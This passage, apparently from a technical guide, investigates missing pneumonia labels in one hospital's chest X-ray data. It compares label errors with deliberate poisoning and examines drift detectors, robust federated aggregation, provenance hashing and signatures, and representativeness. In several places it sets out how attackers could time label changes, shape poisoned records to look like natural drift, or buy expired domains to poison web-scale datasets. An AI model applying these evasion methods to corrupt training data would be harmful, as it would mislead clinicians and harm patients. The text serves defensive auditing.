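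Suppose the 150 missing pneumonia labels are all errors. They would then be among Hospital C's 1,900 "no pneumonia" labels, making 7.9% of those labels wrong. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.079)⁶⁰ ≈ 99%

But finding one wrong label means little, since every large dataset has some. If the ordinary error rate were 2%, a sample of 60 would contain at least one error about 70% of the time. It is more useful to compare the error rate at Hospital C with the rate elsewhere.

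For an 80% chance of telling a rate of 8% from a rate of 2%, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, the team needs about 200 X-rays from each side:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.08 − 0.02)² ≈ 203

On average, the readers would find about 16 wrong labels at Hospital C and 4 elsewhere. The ordinary rate of 2% is only an assumption, and the sample size needed depends heavily on it. If the rate were 4%, the team would need about 550 X-rays per side.

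The calculation also assumes that the readers are always right. If they recognised 90% of pneumonia cases and saw pneumonia in 5% of healthy patients, they would disagree with about 12% of the labels at Hospital C and 7% elsewhere. Telling those rates apart would take about 500 X-rays from Hospital C and as many from elsewhere. Having two experts read each X-ray independently, with a third to settle disagreements, could reduce that number.

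Paediatric radiologists should do the rereading, because at least 1,500 of Hospital C's "no pneumonia" labels belong to patients under 20. If readers used to adults mistook normal anatomy for pneumonia in 10% of these patients, they would wrongly flag at least 150 labels even if every label were correct. A teenager's chest X-ray is a poor control for a baby's, so the comparison patients should also be close in age to Hospital C's.

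If the error rates are similar, the low number of pneumonia labels probably reflects the hospital's patients. If paediatric radiologists confirm a much higher error rate at Hospital C, the labels need correcting, but the cause is still unknown. For example, the radiologists who first read the X-rays may have had little experience with children and missed faint signs of pneumonia.

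## What timing and contributing hospital can reveal

If rereading shows that many of Hospital C's labels are wrong, a team can look for the cause by checking when the errors appeared and whether other hospitals have them too. The answers are useful but easy to misread, because sudden changes and unusual hospitals are both common in medicine.

### Does a sudden change suggest an attack?

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It gives a simple rule about timing. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, meaning that the incoming data have changed naturally. Abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to mean that somebody is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

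The guidance applies this rule only to systems in operation. Hospital C's X-rays are training data, and if they arrived as one finished batch, there is no earlier period to compare them with. The rule becomes relevant to training data when a hospital keeps retraining its model. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) describes automated systems that do this, where data from one month's patients can be used to train the model the next month.

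Even for systems in operation, the rule works poorly in medicine. The NSA's own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, a change that would happen overnight. A hospital could just as suddenly start recording temperatures in Celsius, adopt new diagnosis codes, replace a scanner or move to a new records system. An epidemic can change a ward's mix of patients within a week or two.

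In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI program on three years of past mammograms (breast X-rays) to see how many women it would have recalled for further tests. The program's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before an upgrade to the X-ray machines' software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The AI hadn't changed, and the human radiologists who read the mammograms first never recalled more than 7.9% of women in a month. Using a separate threshold for each software version brought the AI's overall recall rate down to 13%.

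Anyone who followed the timing rule would have suspected an attack. The researchers found the real cause in the image headers, which record the software version. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and recalls jumped on each machine when it was upgraded. This is strong evidence for an innocent cause, since an attacker would have had to match all four dates. It isn't conclusive, because someone who knew the upgrade schedule could have timed an attack to match it.

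Upgrades like this are routine. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data on 498 UK mammography machines across seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. They also cite an upgrade after which an AI recalled about four times as many women, although people could hardly see the change in the images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites also revealed a distribution shift, and the AI's threshold needed recalibration.

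Computer faults can also change which records arrive. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes an error in an old IT system in Grampian that kept 4,992 women's mammograms, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. Somebody who saw only the gap might have suspected deliberate deletion. The women whose images were missing were about the same age as the others and had similar cancer detection and recall rates, so the fault probably didn't distort the patient mix, though a similar fault at a single children's clinic would have.

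The rule doesn't account for how common each cause is. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 sudden, innocent changes for every attack. Even if every attack is sudden, a sudden change has only a 1 in 101 chance of being an attack. The true ratio is unknown, but it could well be higher, because upgrades are frequent and no poisoning of a medical model in clinical use has been publicly confirmed.

### Tampering without a sudden change

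Suppose Hospital C took its 2,000 X-rays over 100 weeks, at 20 a week. If 12.5% of its patients had pneumonia, a typical week would produce 2.5 pneumonia labels. The 150 missing labels could then have disappeared in several ways:

- An insider removes an average of 1.5 labels a week from the start. The recorded rate is about 5% throughout, so there is no change to notice.
- An insider starts in week 41 and removes every pneumonia label from then on. The rate drops from 12.5% to zero.
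- An insider changes 150 old labels in one night, choosing X-rays from all 100 weeks. A chart by X-ray date looks flat, even though the attack was as sudden as possible.

The first two patterns could also have innocent causes. A hospital that has always treated healthier patients would have a steady rate of 5%, and labelling software that broke in week 41 could take the rate to zero.

It can also take a while to see that a change was sudden. If Hospital C's rate fell from 12.5% to 5% overnight, the next four weeks would produce around 4 pneumonia labels instead of 10. Even if the rate had stayed at 12.5%, a count of 4 or fewer would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so a team that checked 50 hospitals every four weeks would expect about one false alarm at each check.

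### Real and false drift in data streams

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, look for a better way to tell natural changes from malicious ones in models that keep learning as new records arrive. They use "concept drift" for any change over time in the distribution of inputs and labels, which is broader than concept shift. Unlike the NSA, they treat sudden change, such as when a sensor breaks, as an ordinary kind of drift.

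For natural drift that happens bit by bit, they write the distribution at a given moment as:

(1 − α) × D₀ + α × D₁

Gradual natural drift can be written as the mixture (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁, where D₀ is the old distribution, D₁ is the new one, and α rises from 0 to 1. Poisoned data follow the same formula if D₁ is the attacker's distribution and α is the attacker's share of the records. An attacker who slowly increases that share would therefore produce a change that looks like the start of natural drift.

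Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds isolated false records, for example by flipping a few labels. Outlier detection may catch some of these at low rates. These records shouldn't set off a false drift alarm, but they can stop the model from adapting properly to a real change. Spreading them over time and across several sources can make them harder to detect.

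In the other kind, the false records form a coherent pattern, such as a series of toddlers with hazy lungs who are all labeled "no pneumonia". Because the records resemble one another, they don't look like outliers or noise. The system can then treat them as a real change in the world and retrain on them. To do this, the attacker needs to know more about the real data.

Their detector is a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns a compressed summary of recent records. It then tries to rebuild each new record, including the label, from this summary. The reconstruction error is:

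R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

Here x and y are the recorded inputs and label, and x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt ones. The label is a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class. Suppose the network rebuilds the inputs perfectly and gives a hazy X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. The error is then about 0.14 if the recorded label is "pneumonia" and about 1.27 if it is "no pneumonia".

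The detector averages this error over small batches of 25 to 100 records and tracks its trend. If the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next, the detector reports drift. To resist poisoning, it switches off inputs that look corrupted and gives less weight to extreme records when it updates itself.

A correct label can also produce a large error, though. A network trained on adults might mistake an infant's thymus for pneumonia, and the correct label "no pneumonia" would then produce the same error of 1.27. The detector would have to treat the infants as either a real change or noise, and treating them as noise would make the model slow to learn from them.

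Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams, each with at least a million records. Six were artificial, and the others came from areas such as particle physics, network security and protein structure. None contained patient data. They simulated isolated attacks by flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random, and coherent attacks by adding 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each.

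With their detector, the model's accuracy didn't drop sharply on any stream, even when 25% of labels were flipped. With five older detectors, accuracy often approached random guessing under isolated attacks and eventually fell below it under coherent ones. Their detector also ranked first on every stream on a robustness score they introduce. The printed formula for this score measures lost accuracy, so lower values should be better, but they treat higher values as better. The formula is probably wrong, since the accuracy results also favour their detector.

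The model stayed impressively accurate under attack. But the experiments didn't measure how often the detector correctly identified the cause of a change, so they don't show that it can tell whether a particular change is malicious.

The method also relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift will become more common in the stream, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of it. Their coherent attacks fitted this assumption, with at most 25,000 false records, or 2.5% of the shortest streams.

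Whether an attack is small depends on what it is compared with. The 150 missing labels would be 0.4% of the team's 40,000 X-rays and 7.5% of Hospital C's, but 60% of the patients at Hospital C who have pneumonia. Data from genuine patients can also be a small share of the total, since Hospital C would supply only 5% of the training data even if nobody had tampered with it.

### When hospitals share updates instead of records

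In federated learning, the hospitals keep their records and a central server sends each of them the current version of a shared model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. The usual method is a weighted average:

new model = old model + Σ pᵢΔᵢ

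Δᵢ is hospital i's update and pᵢ is its share of all the records.

Privacy is the main attraction, but it also makes tampering harder to investigate. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that the server can't verify where an update came from or whether it is correct. The team couldn't have experts reread Hospital C's X-rays without the hospital's help, so it would have to judge the hospital largely by its updates.

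One bad update can shift an average as far as its sender likes. Many defences therefore reduce the influence of updates that differ from the rest, on the assumption that honest hospitals send similar ones, but an honest children's hospital can easily send updates that differ too.

Suppose one parameter controls how strongly a wide shadow beside the heart counts towards "pneumonia". Four hospitals that treat adults send changes of +0.9, +1.0, +1.0 and +1.1. A children's hospital, where the shadow is usually a healthy thymus, sends −0.8. The average is +0.64, so the children's hospital has some effect. The median is +1.0, and it would be the same if the children's hospital had sent −8 or −800. An attacker who wanted the model to overlook disease might send the server the same −0.8.

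### An experiment with skin images

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured how much influence such defences take away from honest hospitals. "Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may send anything. One experiment used about 18,600 training images of skin lesions from six centres. The table shows some results from this experiment when every centre was honest but the server guarded against one attacker. Each centre had equal weight before any defence was applied. Accuracy means balanced accuracy, which counts each type of lesion equally.

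| How the server combined updates | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at the worst-served centre | Centre with least influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 49.6% | 43.8% | All equal |
| Median of each parameter | 44.3% | 37.1% | Centre 0, at 48% of an equal share |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% | Centre 0, at zero |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% | Centre 3, at zero |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% | Centre 0, at 83% of an equal share |

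Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum, as Malkani used it, averages the five closest updates and discards the sixth, even when nobody is attacking. It gave centre 3 no influence, although the centre had 1,807 unpoisoned training images. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy at the worst-served centre fell by 7.

The median-type rules and clipping mostly penalised centres for being unusual rather than small. Centre 0, which lost influence under several rules, had more than half of the images. In a separate heart disease experiment, however, the least influential hospital was the smallest, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. None of the experiments included a children's hospital, but it is fairly safe to infer that one would lose influence in the same way if its updates were far enough from the others'.

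Giving larger hospitals more weight can make results worse. When Malkani weighted the median by number of images, centre 0 alone effectively determined every update. Accuracy at centre 1 was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average.

To separate the harm done by an attacker from the harm of losing that hospital's honest data, Malkani also matched each simulated attack with an experiment in which the hospital didn't take part. When centre 0 attacked and the server used the unweighted median, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Losing the centre's honest data accounted for 7.5 of those points and the attack for the other 3.8. Excluding the centre on a false suspicion would therefore have lowered accuracy by the same 7.5 points.

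A malicious hospital can look ordinary. In one simulated attack on the heart disease model, the malicious updates stayed within the normal spread of the honest ones. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points when updates were combined by taking their median, but hardly changed when they were simply averaged.

Centred clipping was a better compromise. It limits how far an unusual update can pull the model without discarding the update. With no attacker, it barely reduced performance on the skin images. When centre 0 attacked, the attack itself reduced performance by 2.9 points. A children's hospital would keep some influence under this rule, although clipping could still slow the model's learning about children.

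### Can a server tell unusual hospitals from malicious ones?

Some methods don't try to distinguish malicious hospitals from honest ones with unusual data. *ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) divided about 70,000 training images of bowel tissue among ten simulated hospitals. In the main tests, three of the ten sent bad updates. Some of these were malicious, with added noise or reversed signs, while others came from honest hospitals whose images had simulated defects such as grease spots. The method measures the angles between the hospitals' models, ranks the hospitals by how isolated they are and excludes all those beyond the largest gap in the ranking.

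The method worked well against both kinds of bad update and, unlike some alternatives, didn't require an estimate of how many there would be. But it puts attackers and faulty equipment in the same category, "malfunctioning". This is sensible if the only goal is to protect the model, but it doesn't help a hospital work out whether the cause is an attack or a fault such as dirty slides.

Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that their data were homogeneous, so the test included no honest hospital with unusual patients. This omission matters because a ranking always has a largest gap somewhere, so the method as described would have to exclude a hospital even if all of them were honest. With nine honest hospitals for adults and one for children, it would most likely exclude the children's hospital.

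Other defences look for hospitals whose updates are too similar. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes an older method, FoolsGold, which assumes that colluding attackers send nearly identical updates. It performs poorly when honest participants with similar data also send similar updates. FoolsGold might therefore reduce the influence of two children's hospitals that resemble each other, just as Krum might reduce the influence of a single children's hospital that differs from the rest.

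Recent methods try to learn what is normal for each network. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by direction and builds a statistical model of honest behaviour, without requiring trusted data. It is meant to catch "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones, so flagging an update doesn't establish intent.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a method that tracks each participant's loss from round to round. If the loss stalls or jumps, the method reduces that participant's influence without excluding it, and trust can recover if the participant becomes stable again. This seems promising for a children's hospital, whose updates should be unusual from the beginning and stay that way. But a new scanner could also make the loss jump, and an attacker who starts in the first round may never cause a jump. The experiments used handwritten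 digits, so they are weak evidence about hospitals.

The most useful check may be to test how a hospital's update changes the model's performance on patients like those it will be used on. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, warns that removing outliers can flag honest participants when their data differ a lot. For label flipping, it recommends a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, but only if that dataset resembles the deployment population.

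For Hospital C, this means children's X-rays with labels that paediatric radiologists have confirmed. An honest update should usually help the model on these X-rays, while an update from data with many missing pneumonia labels should make it miss more cases of pneumonia. Testing on adults could easily give the wrong result, because an honest update from a children's hospital might make the model slightly worse for adults. If the update did increase missed pneumonia in children, limiting its influence would be justified, but the cause could be faulty labelling software at the hospital rather than an attacker.

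## What provenance records can and cannot prove

Suppose a two-year-old girl has a chest X-ray at Hospital C. The radiologist reports pneumonia, but her label in the team's training data is "no pneumonia". An expert who rereads the X-ray can confirm that the label is wrong. To find out how it became wrong, the team needs provenance records, which document where the data came from and every later change.

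### From the X-ray machine to the training set

Several people and programs handle the girl's X-ray before a model learns from it. An early step is de-identification, which removes names and other details that could identify her.

| Step | What to record | Who could change the data | What would expose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the X-ray | Machine, software version, date, patient's age | Radiographers, anyone with access to the hospital's image archive | A signature made by the machine, or the archive's access log |
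| De-identification | Program, settings, details removed | Staff who run the program | The original image in the archive |
| Labelling | Who or what chose the label, the instructions, any earlier labels | Labellers, whoever maintains the labelling software | The radiologist's report, or a log of label changes |
| Export | A list of files and labels, with their hashes | Hospital IT staff, anyone who can intercept the transfer | Hashes recalculated on arrival |
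| Merging | The source of each record, rules for translating labels | The team's engineers | The list of labels that the hospital exported |
| Preprocessing | Code, settings, a hash of each new image | The team's engineers | A rerun of the code on the original files |

If the hospital exported the label "pneumonia" and the team's copy has "no pneumonia", the label changed after export, and Hospital C's labellers aren't to blame. The cause could be a spreadsheet error or sabotage by one of the team's engineers. The NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives, so the team should keep records at least as good as those it expects from Hospital C.

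### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. A common method called SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different code. Hospital C could use it as follows:

1. Before export, the hospital calculates the hash of its label file x, written h = H(x).
2. It sends the file to the team, and sends h by a separate route.
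3. The team calculates H(x′) from the file x′ that it received.
4. If H(x′) = h, the file is the same. Otherwise, something has changed.

The chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Sending the hash separately from the file matters because an attacker who could replace the file could also replace a hash sent with it.

A matching hash rules out changes since the hospital calculated the original hash, but the file may already have been wrong. If somebody changed 150 labels on Monday and the hospital calculated the hash on Tuesday, every later check would pass. The hash also has to cover the labels, which are often in a separate spreadsheet. Otherwise, the hashes of all 2,000 images could match even if somebody had changed every label.

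Software can do much of this work. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calculates a SHA-256 hash for every file and writes a machine-readable description of the dataset. The program runs on the hospital's own computers, so patient data don't have to leave the building. In tests, checking the dataset against this description caught a removed file and a renamed column before anyone used the data.

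A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because cropping an image or saving it with different compression also changes the hash. The NSA recommends storing each edited image as a new entry with a note of the changes, which keeps the original available for comparison.

### Signatures and logs

A digital signature connects a file to a person or machine. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone can have the matching public key. The signer's software calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the file and the key.

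The NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the new version. If a clerk at Hospital C corrected 20 labels, the corrected version would carry the clerk's signature. A valid signature rules out changes by people without the key, provided nobody has stolen it. A clerk with permission to correct labels could still sign false ones, but the team would know whom to ask. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, add that somebody must check the identity of key holders. Otherwise, an attacker might register a key in the hospital's name.

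The guidance also recommends an append-only log, to which people can add entries but in which they can't alter or delete old ones. A common way to protect such a log is to include the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 401, and so on to the end. That person could use a computer to recalculate all 601 hashes almost instantly, so somebody outside the hospital should keep a copy of the latest hash, which the altered log would no longer match.

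If an insider changed 150 old labels in one night, a chart by X-ray date wouldn't reveal this, but a log of label changes would show the night and the account used. An honest bulk correction would leave similar entries, so the team would still have to ask why the labels changed. The log also can't show changes made before it began or outside the system it covers.

The NSA advises checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the team should stop the run and audit the whole database.

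Berghoff and colleagues argue that full documentation and signatures can later prove, with high probability, that nobody poisoned the data. This requires that the source be trustworthy and that whoever checks the records have at least a sample of the original data. Here Hospital C is the source in doubt, so the team has to rely heavily on the sample.

### When a signature or record is missing

X-ray machines usually save images in a format called DICOM, which combines the picture with a header containing details such as the patient's age. The trade association NEMA publishes the standard. Its *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) allows, but doesn't require, a machine to sign an image when creating it, so that people can check later whether the picture has changed. *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes another signature, for the technician or doctor who approves the image. It covers the picture and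 any details that this person could verify, such as an age shown on the screen. Neither signature would cover a label that somebody later added to a spreadsheet.

Few hospitals may be able to use these signatures. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins explains that most of the DICOM standard's security features are unusable because manufacturers haven't implemented them. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* also reports that many protective measures for hospital image archives aren't commonly used.

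A missing signature at Hospital C would be very weak evidence of tampering. It would be more suspicious if the hospital had a label history for 1,850 X-rays but not for the 150 with false labels, because poor record-keeping would be a less likely explanation for that gap. Even then, one software fault could have caused both the wrong labels and the missing history.

### What happens to the patient's age

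De-identification can remove the evidence a team needs. Under the default settings in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), a program deletes the patient's age and either blanks the birth date or replaces it with a dummy value. It also deletes digital signatures because they include the signer's certificate. It deletes the header's record of earlier changes because that record may contain copies of private details. The program could check the old signature and then sign the new file, but the standard doesn't require this. It does require the program to mark the file as de-identified and record the method.

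These settings could explain some of the zeros and impossible ages in public datasets. If the dummy birth date is 1 January 1900, for example, poorly written software might calculate the girl's age as 126. A hospital can avoid this by choosing an option that keeps age, sex, height and weight. It can also encrypt the original details and store them in the file, so that authorised staff can recover them.

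Some hospitals might release only an age band, such as "under 20". This protects privacy better than an exact age, but it would prevent the team from using narrower bands for age standardisation.

The header and the team's spreadsheet can also conflict. Suppose the header gives the girl's age as 2 and the spreadsheet gives 42. The team should be able to tell which is right from the picture, since age can be estimated from the appearance of the bones, as NEMA notes. If the spreadsheet is wrong, the team should check the spreadsheet's labels too. If the age column has shifted down by one row, every patient has somebody else's age, and the diagnoses may have shifted as well.

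### Labels that software takes from reports

If software took the girl's label from the radiologist's report, the team can rerun the same version of the software on that report. If the result is "no pneumonia", the software probably misread the report. If the result is "pneumonia", somebody or something changed the label afterwards. This is one of the few tests that can distinguish a labelling error from a later alteration, but it fails if somebody has altered the report or the software.

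The test requires access to the reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a collection that allows it, because the reports are in the parent dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and the labelling code is public. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, point out that the reports behind ChestX-ray14 aren't public, so outsiders can reread its images but can't check what the radiologists wrote.

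Labels within one dataset can have different origins. In PadChest, people labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a model trained on those labels did the rest. A record that lists the source only as "radiology reports" would hide this difference. If errors were concentrated among the machine-made labels, the team would want to know how each X-ray's report was labelled.

### Datasets inside other datasets

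Public datasets often contain parts of older ones. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues report that the RSNA pneumonia collection includes about 30,000 images from ChestX-ray14, and that COVIDx, a COVID-19 dataset, in turn includes images from the RSNA collection. Radiologists relabeled the images for the RSNA collection, so the same X-ray can legitimately have different labels in two datasets. Someone who compared the two without knowing this might suspect tampering.

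Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured this kind of overlap in 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. Cryptographic hashes would miss a copy saved in another format, so the team used perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar images. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter than the median. They counted two scans as duplicates if at most 100 of the 4,096 points differed.

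Using this method, some variations on it and manual tracing, the researchers found that 64,888 scans had at least one duplicate. The true number is higher. When they checked pairs by eye, 989 of 1,000 flagged pairs were duplicates, but so were 974 of 4,000 unflagged pairs.

Duplicates make provenance important even for an honest team. If the girl's X-ray is in two datasets, one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, where the same wrong label makes the model's mistake look correct. But a duplicate could also help an investigation, because a copy labeled "pneumonia" would show that the two versions had diverged, though not which came first or why. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore propose a short metadata file, called MAP, in which people who combine datasets list their sources, the changes they made and how they handled duplicates.

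### How documentation reveals a missing age range

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) traces many problems with public datasets to a gap between how people gather, clean and label the data and how others later use them. Documentation is meant to bridge that gap. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) points to Datasheets for Datasets, a standard set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains and how people collected it.

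The children's images in COVID-19 datasets show why the details in provenance records matter. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues note that the Guangzhou collection has no metadata beyond the diagnoses. The children's age range, one to five years, appears only in the collection's description, which is easy to lose when somebody copies the images into another dataset.

A datasheet for a merged dataset should therefore give the age range for every source and every label. An overall range of "1 to 90" would have hidden the problem, but "normal: 1 to 5" beside "COVID-19: mostly adults" would have made it obvious. An empty age field is also useful, because the next team can see that the ages are missing and need to be found.

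*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* reports that people who upload data to sharing platforms often leave documentation fields blank, and that the platforms don't review the fields. Automatic tools only partly solve this. The DICOM details that Al Attrach and colleagues list for their program include the scan type and image dimensions but not the patient's age, so somebody would have to add an age summary.

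### When the content behind a link changes

Some large datasets contain only web links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this. Website names expire if their owners stop paying, and the attacker can buy an expired name and put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the attacker's images instead of the ones its creators saw. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

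To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of one collection, or 0.00025% of the total. This changed how a model classified a chosen image 60% of the time.

Hashes protect users against images that someone changed after collection if the curator calculates a hash for each image at the start and every user checks it after downloading. One release of the LAION-5B image collection included hashes of only the links and captions, which would not have revealed changed images. The NSA recommends hashing the raw data and having curators periodically download the images again to check for changes.

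A strict hash check also rejects harmless changes, because ordinary websites often change their images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still there, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, though most of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing. The researchers also searched two collections for real attacks and found none. One website had a new owner and different images, but the new owner was only showing adverts.

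Perceptual hashes would tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design an image to defeat them. Neither kind of hash would help if the curator were dishonest, a possibility Carlini and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

### What to ask Hospital C

The team should first ask who labelled the X-rays. If software did, the team needs to know which version the hospital used and whether anyone had tested it on reports written by children's doctors.

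It should then ask for the labelling protocol, especially how the hospital labels uncertain diagnoses. Suppose radiologists reported definite pneumonia in 100 patients and "possible pneumonia" in another 150. If the hospital counted only definite cases, that rule would produce exactly the 150 missing labels without any mistake or tampering.

To find out whether labels changed after export, the team can compare its data with the hospital's original list, ideally one hashed or signed at export. It should also ask the hospital to check all 1,900 "no pneumonia" labels against the original reports. To keep this manageable, software can search the reports for words like "pneumonia" and "consolidation", and staff can read the reports it flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

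| Radiologist's report | Label at export | Label in the training data | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | The transfer, or the team's own merging |
| Pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | The hospital's labelling, or changes before export |
| Possible pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | The labelling protocol |
| No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | The image, in case the radiologist missed something |

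These comparisons can show where a label changed but not why. Access logs and interviews may help with that.

The team also needs to know how Hospital C chose these 2,000 X-rays. An insider could have lowered the pneumonia rate by replacing X-rays of sick children with X-rays of healthy ones. Every exported X-ray would still have a genuine image, a correct label and a matching report. To find the omitted X-rays, the team would have to compare the export with the hospital's full list of chest X-rays from the same period.

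## Checking and correcting representativeness

Even if Hospital C's records contain no errors, the team's X-rays may not represent the patients its model will serve.

### Which patients, where, and on what equipment

Petersen and colleagues point out that medical device law already requires manufacturers to specify a device's intended use precisely. In the US, this includes a statement of "indications for use", which describes the disease or condition and the intended patients (*An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting*, 2023). "Finds pneumonia on chest X-rays" gives a team almost nothing to check. "Helps emergency doctors find pneumonia on frontal chest X-rays of patients aged one month or over, taken on fixed or portable machines" is much better, because the team can check its data for each of these details.

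Suppose the team wants to use its model in the emergency department of a new hospital, where 80% of patients are under 20. It has set Hospital C's X-rays aside while it investigates their labels, which leaves 38,000 X-rays. The best guide to future patients is the new hospital's list of chest X-rays its emergency department took over the past year. A list from the summer alone could mislead, since pneumonia is more common in winter.

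The team should clean the ages before comparing them. Khattak and colleagues describe checks for completeness, conformance and plausibility, followed by clinician review. A blank age fails the completeness check, "four" in a column of numbers fails the conformance check, and 126 fails the plausibility check.

The comparison might then look like this:

| | Training set | Test set | Future patients |
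|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Aged 2–19 | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| Aged 20 or over | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Female | 48% | 48% | 46% |
| Severe cases, among patients with pneumonia | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| X-rays from portable machines | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| X-rays taken at the new hospital | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Age is clearly a problem here, though sex is not. The team should also count combinations of traits, because a dataset can have plenty of toddlers and plenty of mild pneumonia but hardly any toddlers with mild pneumonia. The two-sample tests used earlier on Hospital C can help find other differences between whole records.

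Severity is easy to overlook. Suppose the model finds 95% of severe pneumonia and 70% of mild pneumonia, whatever the patient's age. Its sensitivity is 85% on a test set where 60% of the cases are severe, but 75% at the new hospital, where 20% are severe.

### Why the test set needs its own check

The training and test columns match only because the team split one pool at random, so the team also has to compare the test set with the new hospital's patients.

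Suppose the model's specificity is 92% in adults and 70% in patients under 20. On a test set with 5% young patients, the overall specificity is about 91%. At the new hospital it would be about 74%. (This assumes that patients without pneumonia have the same age mix as everybody else, which is close enough here.)

The test set doesn't need to match the new hospital's age mix exactly. The team can include extra X-rays of children, calculate the results for each age group, and average them, weighting each group by its share of the new hospital's patients. At least some of the test X-rays should come from the new hospital, because no other source has the same combination of machines, staff and patients.

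### The STANDING Together recommendations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives 29 recommendations for documenting and using health data. The project behind them, STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on draft proposals, comment on them and then vote on revised versions. In the first round, 194 people voted, and 26 people settled the final list at a two-day meeting in 2023.

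Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who create datasets. They should describe which groups the data include, name any group they know is missing, and explain why. The reason can be a good one, as when a collection of children's X-rays excludes adults. They should also report how many patients have an unknown age or other attribute, and explain who or what produced the labels.

The other eleven recommendations are for teams that use the data. Before testing, a team should decide which groups might get worse results or come to harm. Alderman and colleagues list being very young or very old among the risk factors that apply everywhere. Choosing the groups early limits false alarms from running many tests. The team should then state which groups are under-represented, report the model's performance in each group with its uncertainty, and look for unexpected problems in other groups.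 If it finds a risk, it should write down how it will monitor and reduce it.

The recommendations don't include any numbers. During the project, regulators and others said it was hard to know where to set the bar for acceptable practice, and the final version leaves that decision to whoever applies it. A single minimum would be hard to defend, since the right number of toddlers depends on the task. But a company could follow all 29 recommendations and still conclude that 1% is enough, as long as it gave its reasons. Alderman and colleagues intend the list to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. It records what the participants agreed on, which is weaker than evidence that following it produces better models.

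### How precise are results for a small group?

Suppose the model really does find 85% of the pneumonia in children. A test on n children with pneumonia will usually give a somewhat different figure, with a 95% margin of error of roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n)

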